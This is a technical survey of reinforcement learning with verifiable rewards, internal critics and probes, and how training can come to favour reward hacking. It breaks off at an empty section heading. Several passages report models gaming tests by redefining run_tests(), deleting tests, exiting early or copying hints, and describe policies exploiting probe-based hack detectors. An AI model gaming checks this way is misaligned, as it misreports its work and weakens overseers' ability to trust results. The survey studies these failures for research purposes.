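# Reward hacking and self-evaluation in language models trained on verifiable rewards: when a model's internal critic can be trusted

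## Background: verifiable rewards, critics and probes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming problems with tests. The model attempts each task, the program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model's internal activity during an attempt also holds information about how likely the attempt is to succeed. Researchers have begun to extract that information with small statistical models and use it during training, for example to estimate the expected score or detect cheating. Such an estimate takes little computation, but it comes from the same model that training is changing. An accurate estimate may therefore become inaccurate as training continues, and training itself may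 encourage the errors.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, introduced the name RLVR. Until then, developers had mostly scored responses with a reward model, a second neural network that imitates human preferences. The Tülu team replaced it with a function that gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise, and applied it to roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following. Developers have since used the method at a much larger scale. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that generated over 100 million rollouts (complete responses sampled from the model) in four weeks on about 10,500 processors.

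### One coding task

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. Two hidden unit tests check that the function returns 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 4 for [5, 5, 4]. One response sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the sorted list is [4, 5, 5]. Another response removes duplicates before sorting and passes both. The verifier, which runs the tests, gives a score of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model arrived at the code.

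*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used checks of this kind for code and compared final answers with the correct ones for mathematics. Its model R1-Zero learned to reason from these rewards without prior training on worked examples. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

In the usual notation, x is the prompt, y is a response, and R(x, y) is the verifier's score. The language model is the policy, π, a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response. Its adjustable parameters are θ. Training tries to maximise the average score over prompts and responses:

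J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

In practice most training runs also subtract a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which leaves the logic unchanged.

Nobody can differentiate a set of unit tests, so the training procedure cannot ask directly how a small change in θ would change the score. The REINFORCE formula, the oldest of the policy-gradient methods, gets around this by sampling:

∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)]

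The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make response y more probable. The procedure samples some responses, multiplies each one's direction by its score, and averages the results. With scores of 0 and 1, only passing responses contribute to the average, so the update moves the policy toward them.

This estimate is correct on average but noisy. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x), an estimate of the score to expect on that prompt, so that the multiplier becomes the advantage, R(x, y) − b(x). As Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, set out in their review of the method, a near-optimal choice for reducing the noise is the value of the prompt:

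V(x) = E[R(x, y) given x]

For a verifier that gives 0 or 1, the value V(x) is the current policy's pass rate on x. If the policy passes the second-largest-number task 30% of the time, then V(x) = 0.3. With that baseline, a passing response has an advantage of +0.7 and a failing one has −0.3. Training therefore reinforces each of the rarer successes strongly and discourages each failure mildly. Across many samples, the advantages average zero.

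The average squared multiplier is a rough measure of the noise. In this example, it equals the pass rate, 0.30, without a baseline and falls to 0.21 with a baseline of 0.3. The reduction is much larger on an easy prompt with a 90% pass rate, where a baseline of 0.9 lowers the figure from 0.90 to 0.09. A poor estimate of the pass rate can eliminate the reduction. If the baseline for the 30% prompt is 0.6, the average squared multiplier is 0.30 again. The update still points in the right direction on average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the response being scored.

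### Two ways to obtain a baseline

The value is unknown and changes with every update, so something has to estimate it. Anything that does so is a critic.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older of the two main algorithms, trains a separate neural network as its critic alongside the policy. It also limits how much any one update can change the probability of a token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. The Tülu models were trained with PPO, using a critic that started as a copy of a reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out two drawbacks of training a critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token because the score usually arrives only at the last one.

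*DeepSeekMath* therefore proposed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic network. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Each rollout's advantage is its score minus the baseline, divided by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts per question for R1. If 5 of 16 pass, the baseline is 0.31, and a pass has an advantage of about +1.48 and a failure about −0.67. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), removing the critic saves one full set of model weights in memory, which has to hold only the current policy and the reference model.

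GRPO needs many rollouts because it estimates the value of each prompt from a group of samples instead of using a critic network. Even with sixteen rollouts for a single prompt, the estimate of a true pass rate of 30% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. When every rollout in a group fails, or every one passes, the advantages are all zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning from the reward. For a prompt that the policy solves 2% of the time, this happens in nearly three out of four groups of sixteen. The main reason for looking inside the policy is to find an estimate of the value that needs neither a second large network nor a large group.

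### Hidden states and probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, usually thousands, called activations. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses "neuron" for a single number in that list.

A probe is a small model that predicts some quantity from a hidden state. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant to get its prediction, w·h + c. To build a probe that estimates value, a researcher runs the policy on many prompts, stores the hidden states and the verifier's scores, and chooses the weights and constant that minimise the squared error between the predictions and the scores. The policy already computes the hidden states while writing its response, so the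 probe adds almost no computation.

Two probes described as predicting "success" may be predicting different things. Choi and colleagues give theirs averaged hidden states from the prompt and from the response's reasoning, along with a measure of how evenly the policy spread its probability over possible next tokens. But they fit it to the scores of *other* rollouts on the same prompt, so it learns how hard the prompt is for the current policy, not whether this particular response is correct. Xu and colleagues instead train a two-layer network, rather than a linear probe, to estimate the value of a partial response, which is the chance that the policy will reach a correct answer if it continues from that point. In the coding example, this value starts at 0.3 and falls close to zero once the response has committed to sorting without removing duplicates, unless the policy tends to correct such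 mistakes.

Both count as internal critics, a term that covers any critic drawing on the policy's own activations, output probabilities or judgements about its work.

### Measuring a critic's accuracy

Four measures recur in this literature. Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and outcome, ignoring sign. Correlation, usually Pearson's r, is 1 when predictions and outcomes fall on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half; random guessing gives 0.5. Predictions are calibrated when they match actual pass rates, so that 70% of the responses with a prediction of 0.7 pass. Expected calibration error measures how far predictions are from this by sorting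 them into bins and averaging the gap between predicted and actual pass rates.

These can disagree sharply. For example, suppose two imaginary critics predict the pass rates of four prompts, whose true values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The optimistic critic overestimates every pass rate by 0.2, and the constant critic always predicts 0.4.

| Measure | Optimist | Constant critic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, against true pass rates | 0.20 | 0.20 |
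| Correlation with true pass rates | 1.00 | undefined |
| AUC, on individual responses | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The critics tie on absolute error, but the optimistic critic ranks the prompts perfectly, while the constant critic is perfectly calibrated even though it makes the same prediction for every prompt. The optimistic critic's AUC is only 0.76 despite its perfect ranking, because a prompt with a 70% pass rate still produces failures, and it is impossible to predict from the prompt alone which responses will fail. A moderate AUC for predictions made before the response begins is therefore weak evidence that a critic is bad.

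The right metric depends on the use. A baseline needs the right level, so absolute error is the natural test. A critic that chooses between responses to the same prompt must rank those responses correctly, and a high correlation across prompts is little evidence that it does. An alarm must separate honest from dishonest responses at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

Accuracy measured at one point also does not guarantee accuracy later. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the calibration of related models' confidence on factual questions. Expected calibration error was lower (better) for the reinforcement-trained DeepSeek-R1, at 0.317, than for DeepSeek-V3, at 0.496. In the Qwen2.5 14B family, it was higher for the reinforcement-trained model, at 0.684, than for the ordinary instruction-tuned model, at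 0.598, although a version trained only by imitating worked reasoning was already at 0.692. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of RLVR, but they give no reason to expect calibration to stay the same.

### Reward hacking

The discussion so far has treated the verifier's score as an accurate measure of success. Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing what the task's designers wanted. In the coding example, a policy that could learn or guess the tests could write code that returns 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 4 for [5, 5, 4], with no general method.

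Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding environment with a cruder loophole. A response could bypass the evaluation by redefining `run_tests()`, the function that evaluates the code. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to do this during ordinary training, with no instruction or prior fine-tuning that pointed toward it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists other known exploits, such as deleting tests or exiting early with a success status, and describes the underlying problem, which is that passing the tests only approximates the real aim of a correct fix.

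J does not include intended success, meaning whether the response does what the designers wanted. If one rollout on the 30% prompt overwrites the tests, it therefore gets a score of 1 and an advantage of +0.7, the same as an honest solution. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. A rule-based verifier is harder to fool than a learned one, but a model can still exploit it, for example by overwriting the tests.

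### Four jobs and three failures

An internal critic can take on four jobs in training, and they differ in how much harm a wrong prediction does.

The critic can set the baseline, as in Choi and colleagues' method. The verifier still scores every response, and the critic only supplies the number to subtract from that score. If the baseline for a response does not depend on that response, the critic's errors make learning noisier without changing what the policy is learning to do.

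If a rollout is too long to finish or its tests are too slow to run, the critic's prediction can substitute for the missing final reward. The critic is still trained on the verifier's scores for other rollouts. But on rollouts that are not verified, any error in its prediction enters the update uncorrected.

A critic can also supply the reward itself, without a verifier. The policy might be rewarded for confidence in its answer, or for activations that a probe associates with good responses. One method in the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, treats the majority answer among the policy's own samples as correct and rewards agreement with it. If most of the samples share the same wrong answer, this method rewards that answer.

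A critic can also detect cheating. Wong and colleagues trained a probe to recognise reward hacking and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe's output crossed a threshold. They set the threshold so that 5% of honest responses in their validation data would trigger the penalty. The verifier still rewards passing the tests, and the penalty is meant to cancel that reward when a response passes by cheating.

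A critic in any of these roles can drift, meaning it loses accuracy because the policy has changed, even without any pressure to deceive. A probe fitted when the pass rate was 30% may still predict 0.3 after the policy has learned to pass 80% of the time. The natural fix is to refit on recent rollouts, which Choi and colleagues do at every training step.

Exploitation is the accuracy a critic loses because training rewards the policy for responses or activations that the critic misjudges. The critic's average accuracy before training is a poor guide to this risk, because the policy moves toward whichever errors raise its reward. Wong and colleagues showed this with artificial detectors that were wrong at random 10% or 30% of the time. These did at least as well as real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher initial accuracy, because random mistakes contain no pattern for a policy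 to learn. Refitting the critic may help, but the policy can then adapt to the new one.

In the third failure, the critic predicts the verifier's score correctly, but the verifier is being fooled. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) points out that in software tasks, training rewards the wrong behaviour when a test suite accepts a patch that does not solve the issue. If overwriting the tests becomes so common that the policy passes the second-largest-number task every time, a well-maintained critic will predict 1.0 and have zero error against the verifier. Refitting the critic does not help, because it learns from the corrupted scores.

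Each failure takes different evidence to catch. An audit compares the critic's predictions with fresh outcomes that the critic had no part in selecting. If those outcomes are verifier scores, the audit can expose drift and exploitation, but telling them apart takes further checks, such as whether the errors cluster in the responses that training has been rewarding. An audit that relies on the verifier's scores cannot reveal that the verifier has been fooled, however large the sample. Intended success has to be checked separately, either with tests that the policy could not tamper with or by having a person read the code.

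## What a model's activations and answers reveal about its chances of success

An internal critic can work only if the policy's activations or answers contain information about value. There is a loose theoretical reason to expect that they do, and plenty of experimental evidence, though much of that evidence has more than one explanation.

### Why a policy might encode value

Xu and colleagues start from an idealised case called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns a bonus for keeping its choices random as well as the usual reward. Let s be the prompt plus the text so far, and a the next token. Q\*(s, a) is the expected total of reward and bonus after choosing a and then continuing optimally, and V\*(s) is the best achievable total from s before that choice. The temperature τ sets how much the bonus counts. The optimal policy then satisfies

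log π\*(a | s) = (Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)) / τ

The probability of each token depends on how its value compares with the value of the current position, so a network that produces these probabilities plausibly computes something like value.

However, the formula does not require this. Suppose τ is 0.2 and a response is one token from its end, with two possible tokens whose chances of success are 0.9 and 0.5. The optimal policy picks the better one 88% of the time. It does the same if the chances are 0.5 and 0.1, because only the difference matters. A policy can therefore choose optimally without representing the level of value, which is what a baseline needs. V\* also differs from the pass rate because it includes the bonus for randomness. In the first case, V\* is 0.93, but the policy succeeds 85% of the time. Real language models are not optimal in this sense, and Xu and colleagues present the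 argument as motivation, not proof.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

To look for value directly, Xu and colleagues trained their two-layer probe by temporal-difference (TD) learning. This method penalises the squared difference between the probe's predictions at successive tokens, and compares only the last prediction with the verifier's score. A probe trained to match the final score at every token could rely on fixed features of the question, although that method would be simpler. They then tested the TD probe's prediction at the end of the prompt, before the response begins.

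They ranked the numbers in the hidden state by the total size of the probe's weights on each one, then removed the lowest-ranked. In three early layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC barely fell even when, by their account, less than 1% of the numbers remained. This held on both GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH500 (competition problems). They call the remaining numbers "value neurons" and found similar patterns in Llama and Phi models. A few numbers are therefore enough to predict value about as well as the whole hidden state does, but the other 99% may also carry the information, since value is a single quantity that a network could represent in many places at once.

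Related models share some of these coordinates. Xu and colleagues compared the base model Qwen-2.5-7B with two models trained from it by separate RLVR pipelines. They measured overlap as the number of shared coordinates divided by the number that appear in at least one set. For the top 1% of coordinates, the two trained models shared about 38% of their value neurons, an overlap of 0.236, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. Each overlapped slightly more with the base model, at 0.283 and 0.290, so part of this structure existed before RLVR. It is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from training, because probes fitted to different rollouts from a single model might also select different coordinates, a possibility that Xu and colleagues leave open.

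Xu and colleagues' second probe predicts changes in value. In the coding example, a paragraph that introduces a plan to remove duplicates before sorting might raise the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.9, a TD error of +0.6. They estimated these changes by sampling several completions from each paragraph boundary, and kept only the paragraphs where the estimate changed by more than 0.3. They named the most important coordinates "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. In the examples they plot, one such coordinate peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when the model makes an error.

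The average relationship is much weaker than it appears in those plots. Across all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the mean Spearman rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes was 0.28. Including changes as small as 0.1 lowered it to 0.15. Even so, the probe from the best layer was useful for search. Using it to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice.

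### How much of the signal is question difficulty?

A probe that reads a model's activations on the prompt alone could predict success by detecting hard questions, which an outsider could also do from the text. Comparing the probe with a predictor that has no access to the activations would show whether they add information.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made that comparison for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is very simple. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, w. A new question's score is its position along that direction:

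score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. On TriviaQA, the trivia questions used for training, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.83. A classifier that saw only a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by an unrelated model, did better for five of the six models.

The order reversed when the questions changed. Without retraining, the direction predicted whether a model could name a city's country with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.66 to 0.71 for the text classifier. The activations evidently contain information about what the particular model knows. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" also scored low on the direction, as expected if it measures confidence. But the direction, which was trained on trivia, failed on the math problems in GSM8K, where its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.60.

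Probes trained on the right domain do better. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe predicts with an AUC of 0.881 whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gives an AUC of 0.657, and the probe's inputs exclude anything that prompt length predicts linearly. Length is a weak control, though, because a task's wording can reveal far more about its difficulty.

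*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) included a stronger baseline, a linear model that uses only how often each word appears in the question, with rarer words weighted more heavily. For one small coding model it reached an AUC of 0.86, close to the activation probe's 0.91. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 it scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. Xu and colleagues' value neurons also have only a modest lead over simple baselines. Before the response begins, their average AUC across four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, against 0.62 for question length, and length scored higher on both benchmarks for the smallest model. The 0.67 is also somewhat inflated because it uses the best pruning level in each case.

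Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict how hard a problem is for humans and how often a model solves it, using about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on human students' results. The probes' predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the human ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, the correlation with its success rate fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. They also trained probes to predict whether the majority answer among five samples would be correct. With more reasoning, the AUC of these probes fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A non-linear probe reached 0.76, so some of the information was still there but harder for a linear probe to read. The probes still predicted which problems the model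 would fail better than the human ratings did.

A baseline should estimate difficulty for the current policy, and Choi and colleagues found that their probe often predicts this at least as well as a separately trained critic. Predicting difficulty is a different problem from judging a particular answer.

### Reading correctness during reasoning

Reasoning models often reach several intermediate answers before settling on one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, cut the reasoning into pieces at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". They had another language model extract and grade the answer in each piece, then trained a small probe on the hidden state at the end of the piece to predict whether that answer was correct. On data similar to the training data, most AUCs were above 0.7, and the best was above 0.9. Expected calibration error was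 mostly 0.10 or less. In an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the probe's accuracy was already about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and reached 79% at the end.

Calibration degraded more easily than ranking. For the same model, a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUC of 0.80 and a calibration error of 0.08 on the harder MATH problems, compared with 0.69 and 0.25 on AIME problems. On logic puzzles, its AUC was only 0.56.

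These results pool answers to many questions. If hard questions produce mostly wrong intermediate answers, a probe can score well by recognizing hard questions, without telling a right answer from a wrong one on the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests this with Ouro, a model that passes text through the same layers several times. Across all questions, a probe of the hidden states beat a predictor based on word frequencies in the text by 0.131. Among answers to the same question, the probe scored 0.655 and the text predictor 0.611, and the interval for the difference (−0.035 to 0.124) included zero.

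Another experiment in the same work, which trained a second probe to predict which option the model would choose, suggests why the advantage shrank. On 155 wrong answers, this probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time and the model's choice only 17.4% of the time. For pairs of answers to the same question that ended in different options, it matched each answer's own option 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The hidden states held a good deal of information about the correct answer, but the probe found little about which option a particular response would choose. The experiment tested one unusual architecture on multiple-choice questions, so the result may not apply to ordinary reasoning models.

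### Present or used?

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues stopped the reasoning as soon as their probe gave an intermediate answer a high probability of being correct, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy. They conclude that the models encode correctness "yet fail to exploit it". The experiment supports only the conclusion that the models were not using the information efficiently to decide when to stop. The models may still use it for something else, such as deciding when to check a step.

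Testing whether a model uses the information in its activations requires changing them. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on MATH500. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, and to 1.2% in the worst layer. It was 74.6% when they instead zeroed the same number of random coordinates, and averaged 76.4% when they zeroed coordinates important to a probe trained on next-token prediction. Zeroing the value neurons in a single layer reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four percentage points.

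These results do not establish that the model reasons with an estimate of its own success. Zeroing a coordinate removes whatever information it carries, but it also puts the network in a state unlike any it normally encounters, which can be severely disruptive if the coordinate usually has a large value. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their value neurons may overlap with such coordinates. In one layer, they compared the value neurons with four known types of outlier. Zeroing the most damaging type lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the drop comes from disrupting large-valued coordinates.

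The contrast with factual recall is also ambiguous. General damage to the network could produce the same pattern, because small errors have less room to accumulate in a short factual answer than in a long derivation. Each coordinate may also carry other information that reasoning needs. A more direct test would be to shift the value neurons within their normal range, enough to raise or lower the predicted value, and observe whether the model gives up, checks its work or changes approach. Xu and colleagues suggest this kind of steering as a next step.

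### Three self-evaluations compared

Besides probes, self-evaluation can come from the probabilities that a policy assigns to its own tokens, usually called output confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the product of the token probabilities over the response, so it shrinks as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a confidence of only 0.37. A third source is the number the model states when asked how likely its answer is to be correct.

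*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared all three on two models trained from Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary RLVR. One was trained on mathematics problems and the other on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers had removed some of these paragraphs. They measured output confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier, which gives an idea of how much a more powerful critic could learn.

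| Source of the estimate | HotpotQA: AUC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Mathematics: AUC | Mathematics: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Output confidence | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Output confidence ranked the HotpotQA answers best, but it was almost as badly calibrated as stated confidence. Damani and colleagues explain that the model has usually committed to an answer during its reasoning, so the answer's tokens get high probabilities whether or not it is right. The probe's confidence was at roughly the right level overall, but it ranked the same answers barely better than chance. A critic that gives every answer the same confidence can also achieve the probe's low calibration error. On mathematics, the probe ranked answers better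 than output confidence did. A result about one of these three sources is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

A model's judgement of its work can improve with training. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, propose a method called RL^V that trains one model as both solver and verifier. The reinforcement learning run already produces solutions with scores attached. RL^V reuses them as examples, showing the model a problem and a solution with the question "Is this solution correct? Answer Yes or No". The combined objective is

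J_unified = J_RL + λ J_verify

where J_verify rewards a high probability for the right reply and λ sets its weight. When the model is in use, the probability of "Yes" serves as the solution's score.

The baseline models were trained by reinforcement learning alone and then asked the same question. On MATH500, with 512 solutions per problem and votes weighted by these scores, RL^V was 4% more accurate and used computation up to 32 times more efficiently. On graduate-level physics questions outside the training domain, the gain was over 10%. Learning to solve problems evidently did not make the baseline models equally good at judging solutions.

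The score is limited as an estimate of value because Sareen and colleagues balanced the verification examples between correct and incorrect solutions. When a response contains no clue to whether it is correct, this training teaches the model to give "Yes" a probability of about 50%, even if the policy solves 90% of its problems. This is harmless when the score is used to rank solutions, but the score would need to be corrected before being used as a baseline.

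### How RLVR changes stated confidence

Ordinary RLVR gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in the objective lowers the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

In Damani and colleagues' results, RLVR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA by bringing accuracy closer to the model's stated confidence. The error fell from 0.53 in the base model to 0.37 after training, while accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. A model with 63% accuracy that always stated complete certainty would also have a calibration error of 0.37. The AUC of 0.50 is consistent with this, since it means that stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

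Ma and colleagues avoid this confusion by also reporting a calibration error that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its mean confidence on AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and this overconfidence measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model's reasoning had become more accurate.

One remedy is to include calibration in the reward. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. With R as the verifier's score of 0 or 1, the reward is

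R − (q − R)²

Some methods reward confidence itself, but RLCR checks the model's stated confidence, q, against the verifier's result. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between q and that score. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². On a task with a 30% pass rate, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while claiming certainty earns −0.4. Since p² increases with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the points for correctness, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

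RLCR reduced the calibration error to 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy falls when the reward includes a calibration term. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss, with accuracy of 62.1% with the term and 63.0% without it on HotpotQA, and 72.7% and 72.9% on mathematics. Ma and colleagues, using a different model, found a noticeable drop on AIME problems, which they attribute to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If confident responses are more often correct, reinforcing correct responses also raises average confidence, while the calibration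 term pushes it down in an overconfident model. Their proof leaves out the fact that higher accuracy itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Their own method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning tokens and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state a confidence. It also trains that confidence partly towards the pass rate of the whole rollout group, which is less noisy than a single outcome. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the method matched GRPO's accuracy and beat RLCR's by 4.3%. Its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B.

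Calibration rewards can also only reinforce confidence values that the model produces, a limit that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines. If a model states at least 95% confidence in every rollout, training never rewards it for saying 30%. Good calibration on the training task carries over only partly to other tasks. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the six other datasets. Ordinary RLVR's error on those six was more than twice as large, at 0.46, but 0.21 is still too large for stated confidence to serve as a pass rate on unfamiliar tasks.

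## Predicting the verifier's score is not predicting real success

Most of the probes in the previous section learned from a grader's verdict on each answer. That verdict closely matches real success on mathematics problems with known answers, but it can be much less accurate on programming tasks. A critic trained on such verdicts also learns their errors.

### Two values

Let C(x, y) be 1 if response y does what the designers of task x wanted, and 0 otherwise. The policy then has two values on each prompt. One is the value V(x) used so far, the expected verifier score, written V_R(x) from here on. It is what a critic fitted to verifier scores learns. The other is the expected intended success:

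V_C(x) = E[C(x, y) given x]

The two values differ by the verifier's errors:

V_R − V_C = P(accepted but wrong) − P(rejected but right)

Suppose an honest attempt at some prompt passes 35% of the time, and every honest pass is a real solution. A hack, such as overwriting the tests, always passes and never solves the task. If a share h of rollouts are hacks, the mean verifier score is V_R = 0.35(1 − h) + h, and the real success rate is V_C = 0.35(1 − h). When 90% of rollouts are hacks, the mean score is 0.935 and the real success rate is 0.035. A critic that predicts the mean score exactly would then overestimate real success by 0.90.

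| Share of rollouts that hack | V_R | V_C | Advantage of a hack | Average advantage of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0% | 0.350 | 0.350 | +0.650 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.415 | 0.315 | +0.585 | −0.065 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.175 | +0.325 | −0.325 |
| 90% | 0.935 | 0.035 | +0.065 | −0.585 |

The advantages in the table assume a baseline that always equals V_R. When the first hacks appear, that baseline is 0.35, so a hack gets an advantage of +0.65. An honest attempt that passes gets the same, but one that fails gets −0.35, and honest attempts average zero. Training therefore favours hacking from the start. The accurate baseline removes noise from the update, which helps the model learn hacks just as it helps it learn correct solutions.

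A less accurate baseline would not protect against hacking. With a baseline of 0.9, a hack gets only +0.10, but honest attempts average −0.55, so the gap is still 0.65.

The problem is worst on prompts that the policy cannot solve. If one rollout in a GRPO group of sixteen hacks and the other fifteen fail, the hack's advantage is +3.87 after division by the standard deviation, compared with +1.48 for each pass in a group where five of sixteen pass.

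Real hacks can also fail. If a hack passes with probability g and an honest attempt with probability s, the average advantage of a hack is (1 − h)(g − s). Training therefore favours hacking whenever g is greater than s, regardless of V_C.

### How the gap grows during training

This arithmetic treats hacking and honest solving as two separate options. In a real network they share parameters, so learning one can help or hinder the other. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when hacks gain ground in that case. They treat training as smooth movement up the gradient of the average score, and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses, and let q be the share of hacks among accepted responses. That share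 grows whenever

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term containing q is never negative. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so hacking tends to reinforce itself. The other term depends on what correct responses and hacks have in common. It is positive if the changes that make a correct response more likely than a rejected one also favour hacks over correct responses, and negative if they favour correct responses over hacks. When it is negative, it can outweigh the pressure towards hacking.

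How common hacks are at the start therefore matters. In simulations with a simple artificial policy, Moya and colleagues found that the verifier's score rose whether hacks began as 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted responses. Correctness also rose at 10%, but at 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made this gap easy to reach by fine-tuning the model, before reinforcement learning, on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were hacks.

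A gap of similar size can open without such examples. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems, using an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. The pass rate on that suite rose to 0.86. On a complete suite not used in training, it peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. A critic fitted to the training scores would have predicted the rising pass rate on the incomplete suite.

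### What verifier scores cannot reveal

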